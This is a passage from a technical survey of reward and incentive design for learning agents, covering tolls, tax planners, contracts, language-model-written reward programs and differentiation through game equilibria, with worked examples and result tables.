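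According to Frazier, the standard method assumes that the payoff is continuous and that the designer observes it without noise. Reward design can violate both assumptions. In the lever game with an optimistic response, the payoff jumps from 0 to 9 at w = 1, and a smooth model would predict intermediate payoffs on either side of the jump. In a game with several equilibria, two training runs with the same w can reach different equilibria and so give different payoffs. One lucky run can then set J* too high and mislead the rest of the search. For noisy payoffs, Frazier recommends other criteria, such as the knowledge gradient, which values a trial by how much it is expected to raise the highest predicted payoff anywhere.

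### Tolls in London and 2,000 agents

Mguni and colleagues simulate a version of Braess's network in which the agents send all their traffic through the middle link. The search finds a toll for that link that spreads traffic evenly over the network.

Their larger test is a simplified part of London's road network with 8 nodes and 13 edges. Each toll is a fifth-order polynomial in the traffic on the road, and the designer wants equal flows on a chosen set of roads. After 150 outer evaluations, the search had picked three places to toll (the paper calls them both roads and nodes). The agents trained for 6,000 iterations under these tolls, and their total return ended well above its level without tolls, although subsidies could explain part of the rise if the return includes payments. If every evaluation took that many iterations, the whole search took 900,000 training iterations.

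The other experiment resembles a fleet of freelance taxis. Each of 2,000 agents wants to be near an attractive point but away from crowds, and moving is costly. The designer wants the agents to match a target distribution over the area and measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σₓ M(x) log( M(x)/M*(x) ),

where M(x) is the share of agents at location x and M*(x) is the target share. It is zero only for a perfect match. With two districts and a target of half the agents in each, an 80–20 split gives 0.19 and a 55–45 split gives 0.005.

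In the one-shot version, the divergence fell almost to zero. Mguni and colleagues attribute the remainder to their Gaussian approximation of the agents' density. In the dynamic version, the target changed over three time steps, and the agents' distribution followed it. The large population did not make the outer search harder, because the designer still chose the same few numbers. It didn't make training much harder either, because each agent responded to the crowd's density instead of to each of the other 1,999 agents.

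All these experiments compare the designed incentives only with no incentives. They show that the search finds something useful, but not that it beats 150 random guesses or the toll economists usually recommend, which charges each driver for the delay they cause others. The simulation also takes the agents' intrinsic rewards as given. If real commuters care about something the model leaves out, such as arriving before a school closes its gates, the best toll in the simulation may work poorly on real roads, and more simulated trials will not reveal the error.

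### A planner that learns alongside the agents

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) trains the designer, a tax planner that also learns by reinforcement, without waiting for the agents to converge. At the start of each tax year, the planner's neural network takes in data on a simulated economy and sets the tax rates. Its reward is the change in social welfare. The planner therefore learns a rule for setting taxes from these data, whereas Bayesian optimisation would look for one fixed w.

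In the main simulation, 4 or 10 agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, trade with one another and build houses. A house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. Each simulation lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in increments of 5 percentage points, so there are 21⁷ (about 1.8 billion) possible schedules for each year. The agents get the tax revenue back in equal shares.

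One of the planner's two objectives is equality times productivity. Productivity is total income. Equality is 1 minus a rescaled Gini index, so it is 1 when all agents have the same amount and 0 when one agent has everything. Two agents with 30 and 10 coins have an equality of 0.5 and a score of 0.5 × 40 = 20. If a tax reduces total income to 36 but leaves each agent with 18 coins, the score rises to 1 × 36 = 36. The other objective is an average of the agents' utilities that gives more weight to poorer agents.

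Learning at both levels at once is unstable. Each change in taxes alters the agents' rewards, and the agents' beginner's mistakes distort the planner's. Agents that bear the costs of labour and taxes before they have learned to earn may also stop working, and then they never learn to earn. Zheng and colleagues deal with this through a training curriculum:

- For the first 50 million steps there are no taxes, and the cost of labour rises gradually.
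- For the next billion steps there are taxes, and the cap on the rates rises gradually.
- An entropy bonus keeps the planner's taxes close to random at first, so that agents learn to respond to many different schedules. As the bonus shrinks, the planner starts to optimise.

When the bonus shrank too quickly, the planner failed to improve. Even with the curriculum, welfare swung up and down early in training.

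Zheng and colleagues first checked the method in a one-step economy in which economists know the answer. There the planner arrived at nearly the same taxes as the formula of the economist Emmanuel Saez. In the larger simulation, it did better than that formula:

| Objective | Gain over the Saez tax, 4 agents | Gain over the Saez tax, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | 12% | 8.6% |
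| Weighted average utility | 8% | 2% |

These gains are over a strong version of the Saez tax, whose formula needs an estimate of how strongly incomes respond to taxes. A standard regression gave an estimate of 0.87, but Zheng and colleagues searched for the value that gave the formula its best results, about 3 with four agents.

The formula falls short because it assumes that one person's response to a tax doesn't affect other people. In the simulation, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins reduced the earnings of the two least skilled agents, who never earned that much. The most skilled agent built less and so bought less wood and stone from them. Agents also learned to shift income between years to put more of it in low brackets, but the planner's taxes still produced the highest welfare.

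Repeated runs of the same scenario led to similar tax schedules, which suggests that the results were not due to chance in a single run. But the method does not show that the agents are in equilibrium under the final taxes. Zheng and colleagues also say that the simulation is not grounded in real-world data and that its taxes are not ready for use. Their planner treats the agents as part of its environment, whereas meta-gradient methods differentiate through the agents' learning.

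A designer can also choose from a short list of rewards while the agents keep learning. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with two language-model agents in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*. A solver writes code or abstains, and an auditor tries to write a test that the code fails. If the penalty for wrong code is high, the solver makes fewer errors, but the auditor has less reason to check. The designer picks one of eight reward tables by Thompson sampling, which draws a random score for each table from the current estimate of its value and chooses the table with the highest score. Because a table's value changes as the agents learn, older results count for less.

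Over 80 rounds, the share of samples with wrong code fell from 62% to 29%, while with fixed rewards it stayed around 60%. Each method had only one training run. On a different benchmark, the solver again submitted less wrong code than one trained on a fixed reward (57% compared with 84%), but it abstained so often that the designer's payoff was lower than with the untrained model.

### Contracts that agents would accept

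Unlike the designer of a toll, an employer must offer terms that agents will accept, because workers can refuse a contract. Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) add this condition to the search in *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*. In their game, Clean-up, agents harvest apples that grow only if somebody cleans the river. Starting with five harvesters, the designer decides how many cleaners to recruit, up to five, and what share of the harvesters' rewards to give the cleaners. Harvesters must do at least as well as they did before the cleaners joined, and the cleaners must earn at least zero.

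The designer can tell whether a contract meets these conditions only after agents have trained under it. The method therefore models the designer's payoff and the agents' returns with Gaussian processes. It treats feasibility as a second objective alongside the payoff and searches for the Pareto front, the set of contracts for which neither objective can improve without the other getting worse. At each step it tries the contract that should reveal the most about where that front lies.

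After 20 evaluations, including 10 initial designs, the best contract recruited all five cleaners with a tax of only 4%. Harvesters earned 49.96 on average, compared with 30.27 without recruits. Cleaners earned 0.28, barely above their minimum, so a slightly worse training run could have made the contract look unacceptable.

The comparison with no recruits does not separate the benefit of a well-chosen contract from the benefit of five extra workers. It also does not show that the sophisticated search was necessary. The designer has only two quantities to choose, so 20 evaluations would also be enough to try three tax rates at each of the six recruitment levels.

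### Reward programs written by a language model

In all the searches so far, a person first chooses what can vary, such as the coefficients of a toll. A language model can instead write the whole reward function as a program. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, tested this in Overcooked, a game where two cooks share 20 points for each soup they deliver. The program adds rewards for each cook, such as rewards for useful intermediate steps.

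The language model writes four programs, and a new pair of cooks trains from scratch under each valid one. The model then receives the results, along with statistics such as how evenly the extra rewards were divided, and writes four more. The final choice depends only on points from deliveries, so a program can't win by giving large bonuses to cooks who deliver nothing.

In all four kitchens, cooks trained with the selected programs scored higher than cooks trained on delivery points alone. The smallest gain was from 148 to 188 points per episode, and the largest in points was from 231 to 381. The largest relative gain, from 13 to 153, was in a ring-shaped kitchen where cooks easily block each other. (The paper gives the ring kitchen's baseline as 0.15 soups, but 13 points implies 0.65, which also fits the "nearly 12-fold" gain it reports.) Delivery points alone are a weak baseline, since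 engineers normally add intermediate rewards by hand.

*GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026) used a stronger baseline and tested whether one reward program would work in situations it was not written for. The language model could inspect the game's code, analyse recorded behaviour, and design and run short experiments. In one combat scenario, a team trained on the model's draft reward won 22 of 256 battles. After studying the recordings, the model removed the penalties for individual deaths, kept a shared reward for survival, and revised several other terms. A team trained on the new version won 238.

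Urgun tested six reward programs on three combat scenarios, then used the best one, unchanged, to train new teams on two unseen scenarios. These teams won 89.9% of battles on average, compared with 51.0% for teams trained with the game's built-in rewards. Teams trained with programs from a language model that saw only standard training statistics won 84.2%. Each search was run only once, so luck could explain part of the 5.7-point difference. The more successful search also used 155 model calls, while the other used 18.

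These results concern cooperative teams, in which all the agents share one task. Their owner can give them any reward that helps them learn, and the extra rewards cost nothing. A designer who faces self-interested agents has to pay for incentives and deal with the agents' conflicting goals. Neither paper tests whether a language model can write good rewards under those conditions.

### The cost of a trial

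The searches differ greatly in how much training they need:

| Search | What the designer chooses | Candidates | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mguni and colleagues, London | Toll curves | 150 | A fresh run for each |
| Zheng and colleagues | A rule for setting taxes | Changes throughout training | One joint run of 1.05 billion steps |
| Agarwal and colleagues | One of 8 reward tables per round | 80 rounds | 150 further updates per round |
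| Molina Concha and colleagues | Number of recruits and a tax rate | 20 | A fresh run for each |
| Urgun and Gungor | A reward program | 8 per kitchen | A fresh run of 21 iterations for each |
| Urgun | A reward program for several scenarios | 6 | Three runs of 5 million steps for each, plus up to two trial runs |

Shorter training runs reduce the compute a search needs, but the designer then scores each reward on agents that have not finished adapting to it. A reward that helps agents learn quickly can therefore score higher than one that would lead to a better equilibrium.

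The number of reward parameters matters even more. Trying ten values of each parameter in every combination takes 10 runs for one parameter, 1,000 for three and 10 billion for ten. Bayesian optimisation needs far fewer because each score also gives information about similar modifications. Even so, according to Frazier, most successful applications have at most 20 parameters and a few hundred evaluations. A separate fifth-order toll on each of the 13 London roads would already have 65 coefficients, not counting constants. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (2025), which deals with single agents, splits the problem by writing the reward's terms as code and setting their strengths with Bayesian optimisation.

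Searching by trial and error is difficult because each trial returns a single number, and the designer cannot tell from it which parameter to change. To estimate separately the effect of a small change in each of 65 coefficients, the designer would need 66 training runs for every step.

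## How can the designer differentiate through an equilibrium?

The designer can avoid those 66 training runs if it knows the agents' rewards well enough to write down the conditions that hold at an equilibrium. Differentiating these conditions shows how the equilibrium shifts with each coefficient, so the designer needs to solve the game only once per step.

### The hypergradient

Let a be a list of numbers that describes the agents' behaviour, such as their actions or the parameters of their policies. Let F(a, w) be the list of their marginal rewards, which are the derivatives of each agent's modified reward with respect to its own entries in a. If every agent is free to move a little in any direction, then at an equilibrium

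F(a, w) = 0.

When w changes slightly, a has to change so that F stays at zero. Differentiating both sides gives

(∂F/∂a)(da/dw) + ∂F/∂w = 0, and therefore da/dw = −(∂F/∂a)⁻¹ ∂F/∂w.

This step is called implicit differentiation. The term ∂F/∂w measures how the modification changes the agents' incentives before anyone reacts. The matrix ∂F/∂a measures how a change in any agent's behaviour affects everyone's incentives, and its inverse turns the initial push into the joint adjustment that restores equilibrium. The chain rule then gives the hypergradient:

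dJ/dw = ∂J/∂w + (∂J/∂a)(da/dw).

The first term is the direct effect of w, such as giving more reward for the same behaviour, and the second is its effect through the agents' response. The designer can compute −(∂J/∂a)(∂F/∂a)⁻¹ once and multiply it by ∂F/∂w, so finding the gradient for 65 coefficients takes little more computation than for one.

### A toll on effort

Suppose two agents fish the same lake and choose efforts a₁ and a₂. Agent i's modified reward is

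(1 + w)aᵢ − aᵢ²/2 − 0.5aᵢaⱼ,

where j is the other agent. The last term is the loss from sharing the lake, and w is a subsidy per unit of effort, or a toll if it is negative. Setting the marginal rewards to zero gives 1 + w − aᵢ − 0.5aⱼ = 0 for each agent, so both choose an effort of (1 + w)/1.5. The derivative of this effort with respect to w is 2/3.

Implicit differentiation gives the same answer. Here ∂F/∂w is a column of ones, and ∂F/∂a is

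[ −1 −0.5 ]
[ −0.5 −1 ]

so da/dw is 2/3 for each agent. A designer who ignored the agents' reactions to each other would hold aⱼ fixed and get a derivative of 1. In fact, when both agents fish more, each makes fishing less worthwhile for the other, which cancels a third of the direct effect.

Now suppose the designer wants to maximise the agents' joint intrinsic payoff, which is s − s²/2 when their total effort is s. This is highest at s = 1, or 0.5 each. Without a toll, they each choose 2/3 and their joint payoff is 0.44. Setting w = −0.25 lowers each agent's effort to 0.5 and raises the joint payoff to 0.5. At that point, an extra unit of one agent's effort lowers the other's intrinsic payoff by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which equals the toll.

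To cut effort from 2/3 to 1/2, a designer who used a derivative of 1 would set a toll of 1/6, and effort would fall only to 0.56. The designer could notice the shortfall and keep raising the toll to 0.25, which would bring effort down to 1/2. But the same error can also make the designer settle on the wrong subsidy. Suppose the designer earns 2 from each unit of effort and pays the subsidy w itself. It would settle on w = 0.5 and earn a net 3 with the correct derivative, but would settle on w = 0.8 and earn a net 2.88 with a derivative of 1.

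The error can even give the designer's gradient the wrong sign. Suppose the designer can subsidise only agent 1, and each unit of subsidy raises agent 1's effort by 4/3 and lowers agent 2's by 2/3. Suppose also that the designer values agent 2's effort three times as much as agent 1's and ignores the cost of payments. Each unit of subsidy then changes the designer's payoff by 4/3 − 3 × 2/3 = −2/3, but a designer who ignored the agents' reactions to each other would expect a gain of 1.

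Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026) identify conditions under which the designer can safely ignore these reactions in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*. Their designer doesn't know the agents' private costs, so it cannot compute da/dw. Instead, it changes each agent's payment in proportion to how much the designer values a small increase in that agent's action. They prove that this improves the designer's objective whenever the game is strongly monotone. In the lake example, the designer would raise the two subsidies in the ratio 1 to 3, and the gain from subsidising agent 2 would outweigh the loss from subsidising agent 1. The proof requires a separate payment for every agent and an objective that depends only on their actions, so it doesn't cover a designer who can subsidise only one agent or one who counts the cost of subsidies.

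### Equilibria at the edge

As at the pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt, the condition F(a, w) = 0 can fail when agents are at the edge of the allowed range. For example, a toll above 1 makes both agents stop fishing, and their marginal rewards are then negative. A variational inequality covers equilibria at the edge as well as those inside it. It requires that

⟨F(a*, w), a − a*⟩ ≤ 0 for every allowed a,

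which means that no allowed small change from a* benefits the agent that makes it. If a* is not at an edge, the condition reduces to F = 0. When each agent's payoff is concave in its own action, the solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-End Learning and Intervention in Games*, differentiate through this condition by rewriting it as a fixed point:

a* = P(a* + rF(a*, w)).

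Here r is any positive step size, and P replaces a point outside the allowed set with the nearest point inside it. In other words, if the agents take a step in the direction of their marginal rewards and P then undoes any move past the edge, they end up where they started. Write h(a, w) for the right-hand side with a in place of a*. Implicit differentiation then gives

da*/dw = (I − ∂h/∂a)⁻¹ ∂h/∂w,

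where I is the identity matrix. For a toll above 1, the derivative of P makes da*/dw zero, because a slightly different toll would still leave both agents at zero effort. At a toll of exactly 1 the response has a kink and no derivative.

The designer can also find the equilibrium by applying h repeatedly and differentiating each step, a method called unrolling. With r = 1 in the lake game, each agent's new effort is 1 + w minus half the other's old effort. If both start from a fixed effort, the derivative of effort with respect to w is 1 after one step, the same value the designer got by ignoring the agents' reactions. Over the next three steps it is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, and it approaches 2/3.

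Li and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if the game is strongly monotone near the equilibrium. Implicit differentiation then takes less computation, because it uses only the final point, while unrolling goes back through every step. On a version of Braess's network, both methods matched a numerical estimate of how total travel time changes with the capacity of the middle road. Extra capacity made traffic worse only when demand was intermediate.

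Their other experiment shows how much the result depends on knowing the agents' rewards. In a simulated city, travellers choose between driving and public transport, and the designer sets tolls on driving to reduce total travel time. Crowding costs on public transport may rise by at most 15%. With the true rewards, the designer cut travel time by 10.2% and reached the crowding limit exactly. It then designed tolls using rewards estimated from observed traffic, with four different settings for the estimation:

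| Rewards used to design the tolls | Cut in travel time | Rise in crowding costs |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 10.2% | 15.0% |
| Estimate A | 11.1% | 16.5% |
| Estimate B | 25.8% | 54.3% |
| Estimate C | 31.4% | 261.5% |
| Estimate D | 8.4% | 12.0% |

Estimates B and C led to tolls that pushed far too many people onto public transport. Both hypergradients were computed correctly, but for the wrong game.

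### Zero-sum Markov games

In a Markov game, *a* contains the parameters of the agents' policies. Before differentiating, designers usually add an entropy bonus, which removes the jumps seen in the lever game. The bonus also keeps the probability of every action above zero, so the equilibrium is never at an edge and F = 0 applies. *What game are we playing?* (2018) uses this approach for one-shot zero-sum games. It finds the regularised equilibrium by Newton's method, which repeatedly solves a linear system with the same matrix that implicit differentiation needs.

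Wang and colleagues extended the approach to zero-sum Markov games in a framework called Differentiable Arbitrating. Each player receives a bonus for its own randomness and an equal penalty for its opponent's, so the game remains zero-sum and has a unique equilibrium. The designer then repeats three steps:

1. Train the players to equilibrium under the current w.
2. Estimate ∂F/∂a and ∂F/∂w from episodes played with the final policies.
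3. Compute the hypergradient and adjust w.

The training algorithm can be a black box, because the designer differentiates the conditions that the final policies satisfy and not the training that produced them. To estimate the derivatives, it uses a standard identity from reinforcement learning. If R is player i's total discounted reward in an episode, the derivative of its value with respect to its policy parameters φᵢ is

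E[ R × Σₜ ∂ log πᵢ(aₜ | sₜ)/∂φᵢ ].

The transition probabilities do not appear, so the designer only has to average over recorded episodes. The entropy bonus adds similar terms. Differentiating once more gives both required matrices. But the designer needs access to the policies' parameters and must know how the modified reward depends on w.

(The paper's printed formula for the hypergradient omits a transpose. This matters in a zero-sum game, where ∂F/∂a is generally not symmetric, and leaving it out reverses the sign of the players' effects on each other.)

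Wang and colleagues prove that the smallest squared hypergradient found in T updates shrinks at least as fast as 1/T. The designer therefore approaches a point where small changes in w no longer help, though this may not be the best w. The proof assumes exact equilibria and a smooth objective. In games with more players or without the zero-sum property, the framework also needs monotonicity to make the regularised equilibrium unique.

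They tested the method on two small grid worlds in which the designer wants the players to visit more of the grid. In Running with Scissors, two players collect rocks, papers and scissors for 25 steps, and their collections determine who wins. The best collection is an even mix, so players tend to stop exploring once they have one. In the other game, a predator chases a prey that is trying to reach its nest. The designer sets the values of two bonuses in each game, coins in the first and pools of water in the second. One player's bonus is deducted from the other's reward, so the bonuses don't change the players' total reward.

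| Method | Times the game was solved | Hours each time | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypergradient | 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 12 | 3 | 36 |
| Grid search | 100 | 3 | 300 |

The hypergradient method also found bonuses that led to more exploration than the best grid-search result. With these bonuses, the prey circled to visit the pools and no longer waited in one place. Bayesian optimisation can work well with only two coefficients, so the hypergradient method's advantage could be larger with dozens, but the experiments did not test this.

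### One network for many games

All these methods start again for each new game. In Deep Incentive Design, Thoma and colleagues train a neural network, the mechanism generator, to design incentives for a whole class of one-shot games. Its input is a description of the particular problem, called the context, and its output is a set of payments, taxes or payoffs that defines the induced game. A second network, the differentiable equilibrium block, predicts how agents will play that game. The designer's loss depends on this prediction, and its derivative passes back through both networks:

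dL/dθ = ∂L/∂θ + (∂L/∂σ)(dσ/dG)(dG/dθ),

where L is the loss, θ the generator's weights, G the induced game and σ the predicted equilibrium. The block is trained beforehand and stays fixed, so only the generator changes.

A block of this kind needs a single equilibrium to predict, but a game may have many Nash equilibria that appear and disappear as payoffs change. Thoma and colleagues therefore use correlated equilibria, which form a convex set, and select the one with the highest entropy. They also use coarse correlated equilibria, in which an agent must decide whether to follow its recommendation before seeing it. In both cases, agents may forgo gains of up to 0.01. With this slack, the selected equilibrium changes at a bounded rate with the payoffs, so it has a derivative almost everywhere.

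This choice makes the derivative exist, but it is also an assumption about how the agents behave. In the Stag Hunt without slack, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium has both agents hunting 37% of the time, both gathering 26%, and only one hunting the remaining 37%. Their total reward averages 6.2, but if they settle on joint gathering, it is 4.

The generator handles two-player games with 2 to 16 actions per player. Its architecture treats games that differ only in the labels of players or actions as the same game, so it needs fewer weights and can handle different sizes. Thoma and colleagues trained a generator for each of three tasks:

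- **Contracts.** Two agents' costly actions lead to an outcome, and the designer sees only the outcome. In the paper's illustration, a father comes home to a Christmas tree that is standing, burnt or still in its box, and doesn't know which of his two children helped. The generator sets non-negative payments for each outcome.
- **Target equilibria.** The generator receives a random distribution over joint actions and has to produce a game whose equilibrium is close to it. The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.
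- **Scheduling.** Two agents each choose a machine for their job, and the generator sets taxes to make the last machine finish sooner. A typical job takes about one unit of time.

Training took between 6 and 15 hours on one high-end processor. The trained generator can then handle a new problem in a single pass. Thoma and colleagues evaluated each design with the block's prediction and with a conventional solver that computes the equilibrium to high accuracy. They also ran a local search of up to 4,000 evaluations per problem to see how much it could improve the designs.

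| Task and measure | Equilibrium | Block | Accurate solver | Accurate solver after local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: gain in designer's payoff | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Target equilibria: divergence | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.028 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 | −0.352 |
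| | Coarse correlated | −0.211 | −0.050 | −0.077 |

The gains in the first and third tasks are relative to no intervention. In the second task, a game whose equilibrium is uniformly random play would have a divergence of 0.400. On average, the generator beat these baselines in every row, even with the accurate solver.

But in some cases, most of the benefit disappeared when the accurate solver replaced the block. For correlated equilibria, the gain from contracts fell by 80%, and only 52% of the contracts left the designer at least as well off as offering none. For taxes, the figure was 57%. Thoma and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to exploit the block's errors, and that continuing to train the block on the generator's games could help. The local search also found much better contracts, so a designer with time has reason to search beyond the generator's first answer.

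The baselines are weak, and the paper does not compare the generator with another method that designs incentives from scratch. Thoma and colleagues knew of no existing algorithm they could run for contracts with several agents.

### Where differentiation fails

Implicit differentiation requires the matrix ∂F/∂a to be invertible, and it can be singular even when the outcome the designer cares about is unique. In a traffic game, the flow on every road may be unique while many different assignments of drivers to routes produce it, so the assignment has no well-defined derivative. According to Li and colleagues, unrolling still works in this case if the solver converges, because it differentiates the particular assignment that the solver reaches.

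Neural-network policies cause a similar problem. A typical network computes a score for each action and converts the scores into probabilities, and adding 1 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Entropy regularisation can make the equilibrium probabilities unique, but different parameters can still produce them. The designer has to remove the redundant parameter directions, or add a small multiple of the identity matrix and accept some error.

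With several equilibria, the hypergradient describes only the one the agents are at. Take the Stag Hunt with an entropy bonus of temperature τ and a payment b for each hunter. If both agents hunt with probability p, implicit differentiation gives

dp/db = p(1 − p) / (τ − 3p(1 − p)).

Suppose τ = 0.1, b = 0 and the agents almost always gather. Then p is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and dp/db is about 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the designer maximises the agents' total intrinsic reward minus payments, the hypergradient is slightly negative, because a rare hunter would collect the bonus but almost never meet another hunter. A designer who follows the hypergradient will therefore never offer a bonus. Yet a bonus just above 1.56 would eliminate the gathering equilibrium, and the agents would switch to hunting almost all the time, raising the designer's payoff from 4 to about 6.9.

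As 3p(1 − p) approaches τ just before the switch, the matrix approaches singularity and the derivative grows without limit. The hypergradient is therefore almost zero where the designer needs to make a large change, and enormous where a tiny change would be enough. Unrolling does not avoid this problem. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (Corecco, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) proves that unrolled derivatives converge to those of an equilibrium under a condition that, in this game, amounts to 3p(1 − p) < τ.

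Large state spaces also make ∂F/∂a hard to store. With 1,000 states and five actions, the policies of two agents contain 8,000 free probabilities, so the matrix has 64 million entries. A designer can solve the linear system without storing the whole matrix, but in a Markov game it still has to estimate second derivatives from sampled episodes, and these estimates are noisy. Equilibrium blocks avoid the matrix, but the computation they require grows with the number of joint actions, which exceeds a million for just five agents with 16 actions each.

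When the agents are interchangeable, Corecco and colleagues replace them with a continuous population, so the size of the problem no longer depends on the number of agents. For N agents, the approximation error is at most on the order of 1/√N if rewards and transitions vary smoothly. They then unroll the solver and backpropagate through its T steps, using memory proportional to √T rather than the usual T. In practice, this reduced memory use by up to 80%.

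Even in the small grid worlds of Wang and colleagues, solving the game took three hours of each update, and computing the derivatives added only about half an hour.

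## Can the designer avoid solving the game at every step?

In those grid worlds, the designer trains the players for three hours, uses the resulting equilibrium to calculate one hypergradient, changes the reward parameters w, and starts again. Much of this computation goes into finding precise equilibria for rewards that the designer soon discards.

The designer can let the agents take only a few learning steps and differentiate through those. Each update then takes little computation, but this can lead to the wrong rewards. With a single learning step in the lake game, a designer who earns 2 from each unit of effort settles on a subsidy of 0.8 instead of 0.5, and further updates don't correct it.

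The designer can save time in two better ways. It can update the rewards while the agents are still adjusting, using a formula that becomes correct as they settle. Or it can drop the equilibrium constraint and subtract from its objective a penalty for whatever the agents could still gain by deviating.

### Updating rewards and behaviour together

The single-loop method of Liu and colleagues repeats two small steps:

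1. Each agent adjusts its action in the direction of its marginal reward under the current w.
2. The designer puts the agents' current actions into the hypergradient formula, as if they were an equilibrium, and adjusts w.

The designer's estimate is wrong at first because the agents are not yet in equilibrium. But the formula includes their reactions to one another, so the error disappears as they approach equilibrium. If the designer and the agents both stop adjusting, the agents' marginal rewards are zero, so their actions are an equilibrium and the estimate is the true hypergradient. The process therefore cannot settle on the wrong subsidy of 0.8.

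Suppose the lake game starts with no effort and no subsidy. In each round, each agent changes its effort by 0.5 times its marginal reward, and the designer changes the subsidy by 0.1 times its estimated hypergradient. The subsidy is 0.42 after 5 rounds, 0.485 after 10 and within 0.001 of the optimum after 20, and the designer never has to solve the game for any intermediate subsidy.

The agents must move fast enough to keep up with an equilibrium that shifts whenever w changes. If feedback is noisy, as when bad weather affects a day's travel times, both the agents' and the designer's steps must also shrink. For agents whose actions can be any numbers, Liu and colleagues make the agents' steps in round k proportional to k^(−2/3) and the designer's to k^(−1). By round 1,000, the agents' steps are 1/100 of their original size and the designer's are 1/1,000. The expected squared distance from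 the best w shrinks at least as fast as k^(−2/3), so halving this bound takes about 2.8 times as many rounds.

When agents choose probabilities, each agent multiplies the probability of every action by an exponential function of its marginal reward and rescales the results to add up to 1. An action whose probability is almost zero recovers very slowly, even if a later w makes it attractive. After each step, the algorithm therefore mixes in a little of the uniform policy, and it reduces this share over time. The guaranteed rate falls to k^(−2/7), so halving the bound takes about 11 times as many rounds. (The theorem gives the designer's steps as k^(−1/2), but the proof uses k^(−1), and one of its inequalities fails for the larger steps.)

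### When the single loop finds the best rewards

Liu and colleagues prove convergence to the global optimum under three main conditions:

- **The agents' game.** For every w, the game has one equilibrium, and it is strongly stable. This means that from any other point, the agents' marginal rewards point towards the equilibrium on balance, and more strongly the further away they are. The matrix in the hypergradient formula must also be invertible everywhere.
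- **The designer's payoff.** Once the agents' response is included, the payoff is strongly concave in w, so it has a single peak and curves downwards everywhere.
- **The feedback.** Any noise in the agents' marginal rewards averages out to zero and has limited variance.

The condition on the payoff is hard to check in advance because it depends on the agents' equilibrium response, which the designer has not computed. It holds in the lake example, where the payoff is a downward-curving parabola, but fails for the smoothed lever, whose payoff curves upwards when w is well below 1. According to Liu and colleagues, the algorithm still converges to a local optimum without this condition.

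If a game has several isolated equilibria, the method can still work near each of them, and it finds rewards suited to the one the agents' learning reaches. A continuous range of equilibria is harder. In one of the paper's examples, ten travellers choose among four routes built from four roads. The equilibrium flows on the roads are unique, at 6, 4, 3 and 7, but anywhere from 0 to 3 travellers can be on the first route, so the matrix is singular. Liu and colleagues add an entropy-like term to the travellers' costs, which leaves one equilibrium.

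Their first experiment sets emission taxes for 100 firms that sell the same product. Cleaner firms have higher production costs, and each firm has its own tax rate. On a 2017 laptop, the single loop needed more updates than two methods that solve the game each time, but each update was much faster:

| Method | Updates | Milliseconds per update | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the game, then differentiate through the solver | 519 | 137.89 | 71.56 |
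| Solve the game, then differentiate implicitly | 626 | 18.04 | 11.29 |
| Single loop | 813 | 2.57 | 2.09 |

The second experiment sets tolls on 20 roads in a standard model of Sioux Falls, with noisy travel costs. Without the uniform mixing, some route probabilities reached the edge of their range and the algorithm failed after a few rounds. Of the four settings tested, the step sizes in the theorem gave the fastest and most stable convergence.

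The single loop avoids repeatedly computing the equilibrium, but the designer still needs the matrix of derivatives of the agents' marginal rewards and has to solve a linear system in every round. The results also cover only one-shot games, and the proof requires the agents to learn at prescribed rates. A designer can set those rates in a simulation, but not for real commuters.

*Achieving Hierarchy-Free Approximation for Bilevel Programs With Equilibrium Constraints* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) avoids differentiating through the equilibrium by replacing the bilevel problem with two single-level problems. One gives an upper bound on the minimum of the designer's objective, and the other gives a lower bound. Both problems have a step parameter T, and for a wide range of games, increasing T brings the bounds as close together as the designer likes. The gap between the bounds limits how much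 better any other design could be than the one found.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

A penalty method needs a number that shows how far the agents are from equilibrium. Add up what each agent could gain by switching to its best response while the others stay as they are:

G(w, π) = Σᵢ [ maxᵨ Vᵢ(ρ, π₋ᵢ; w) − Vᵢ(π; w) ].

Here ρ ranges over agent i's policies, and each value is an average over starting states. No term can be negative, because an agent can always keep its current policy. So the sum is zero exactly when no agent can gain by deviating, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

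In 1955, Nikaido and Isoda introduced a function that adds up the gains from any given set of deviations, and G is its maximum. Papers on reward design usually call G itself the Nikaido-Isoda function, while *ApproxED* (2023) calls it exploitability.

In the Stag Hunt, G is 0 when both agents hunt or both gather, and 3 when only one hunts. If both choose at random, each earns 2.75 on average and could gain 0.25 by always gathering, so G = 0.5. For pure outcomes, G also equals the price Monderer and Tennenholtz derived for making an outcome dominant by promising payments.

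In a two-player zero-sum game, let V be player 1's value. The players' current values cancel, leaving

G(w, π) = maxᵨ V(ρ, π₂; w) − minᵨ V(π₁, ρ; w).

*Projected Variational Quantum Extragradient for Zero-Sum Games* (2026) notes that G is at least as large as the most either player can gain by deviating, and at most twice the larger of the two gains. If G is 0.02, neither player can gain more than 0.02.

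### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

The designer can now maximise

J(w, π) − λG(w, π)

over w and π together, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. During the search, π is the designer's proposal for how the agents will behave, and the penalty makes it costly to propose behaviour that the agents would abandon.

The lever game shows why λ must be large enough. Suppose the designer proposes a payment w of at most 1 and a probability p that the agent pulls. The agent could gain p(1 − w) by never pulling, so the penalised payoff is

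p(10 − w) − λp(1 − w).

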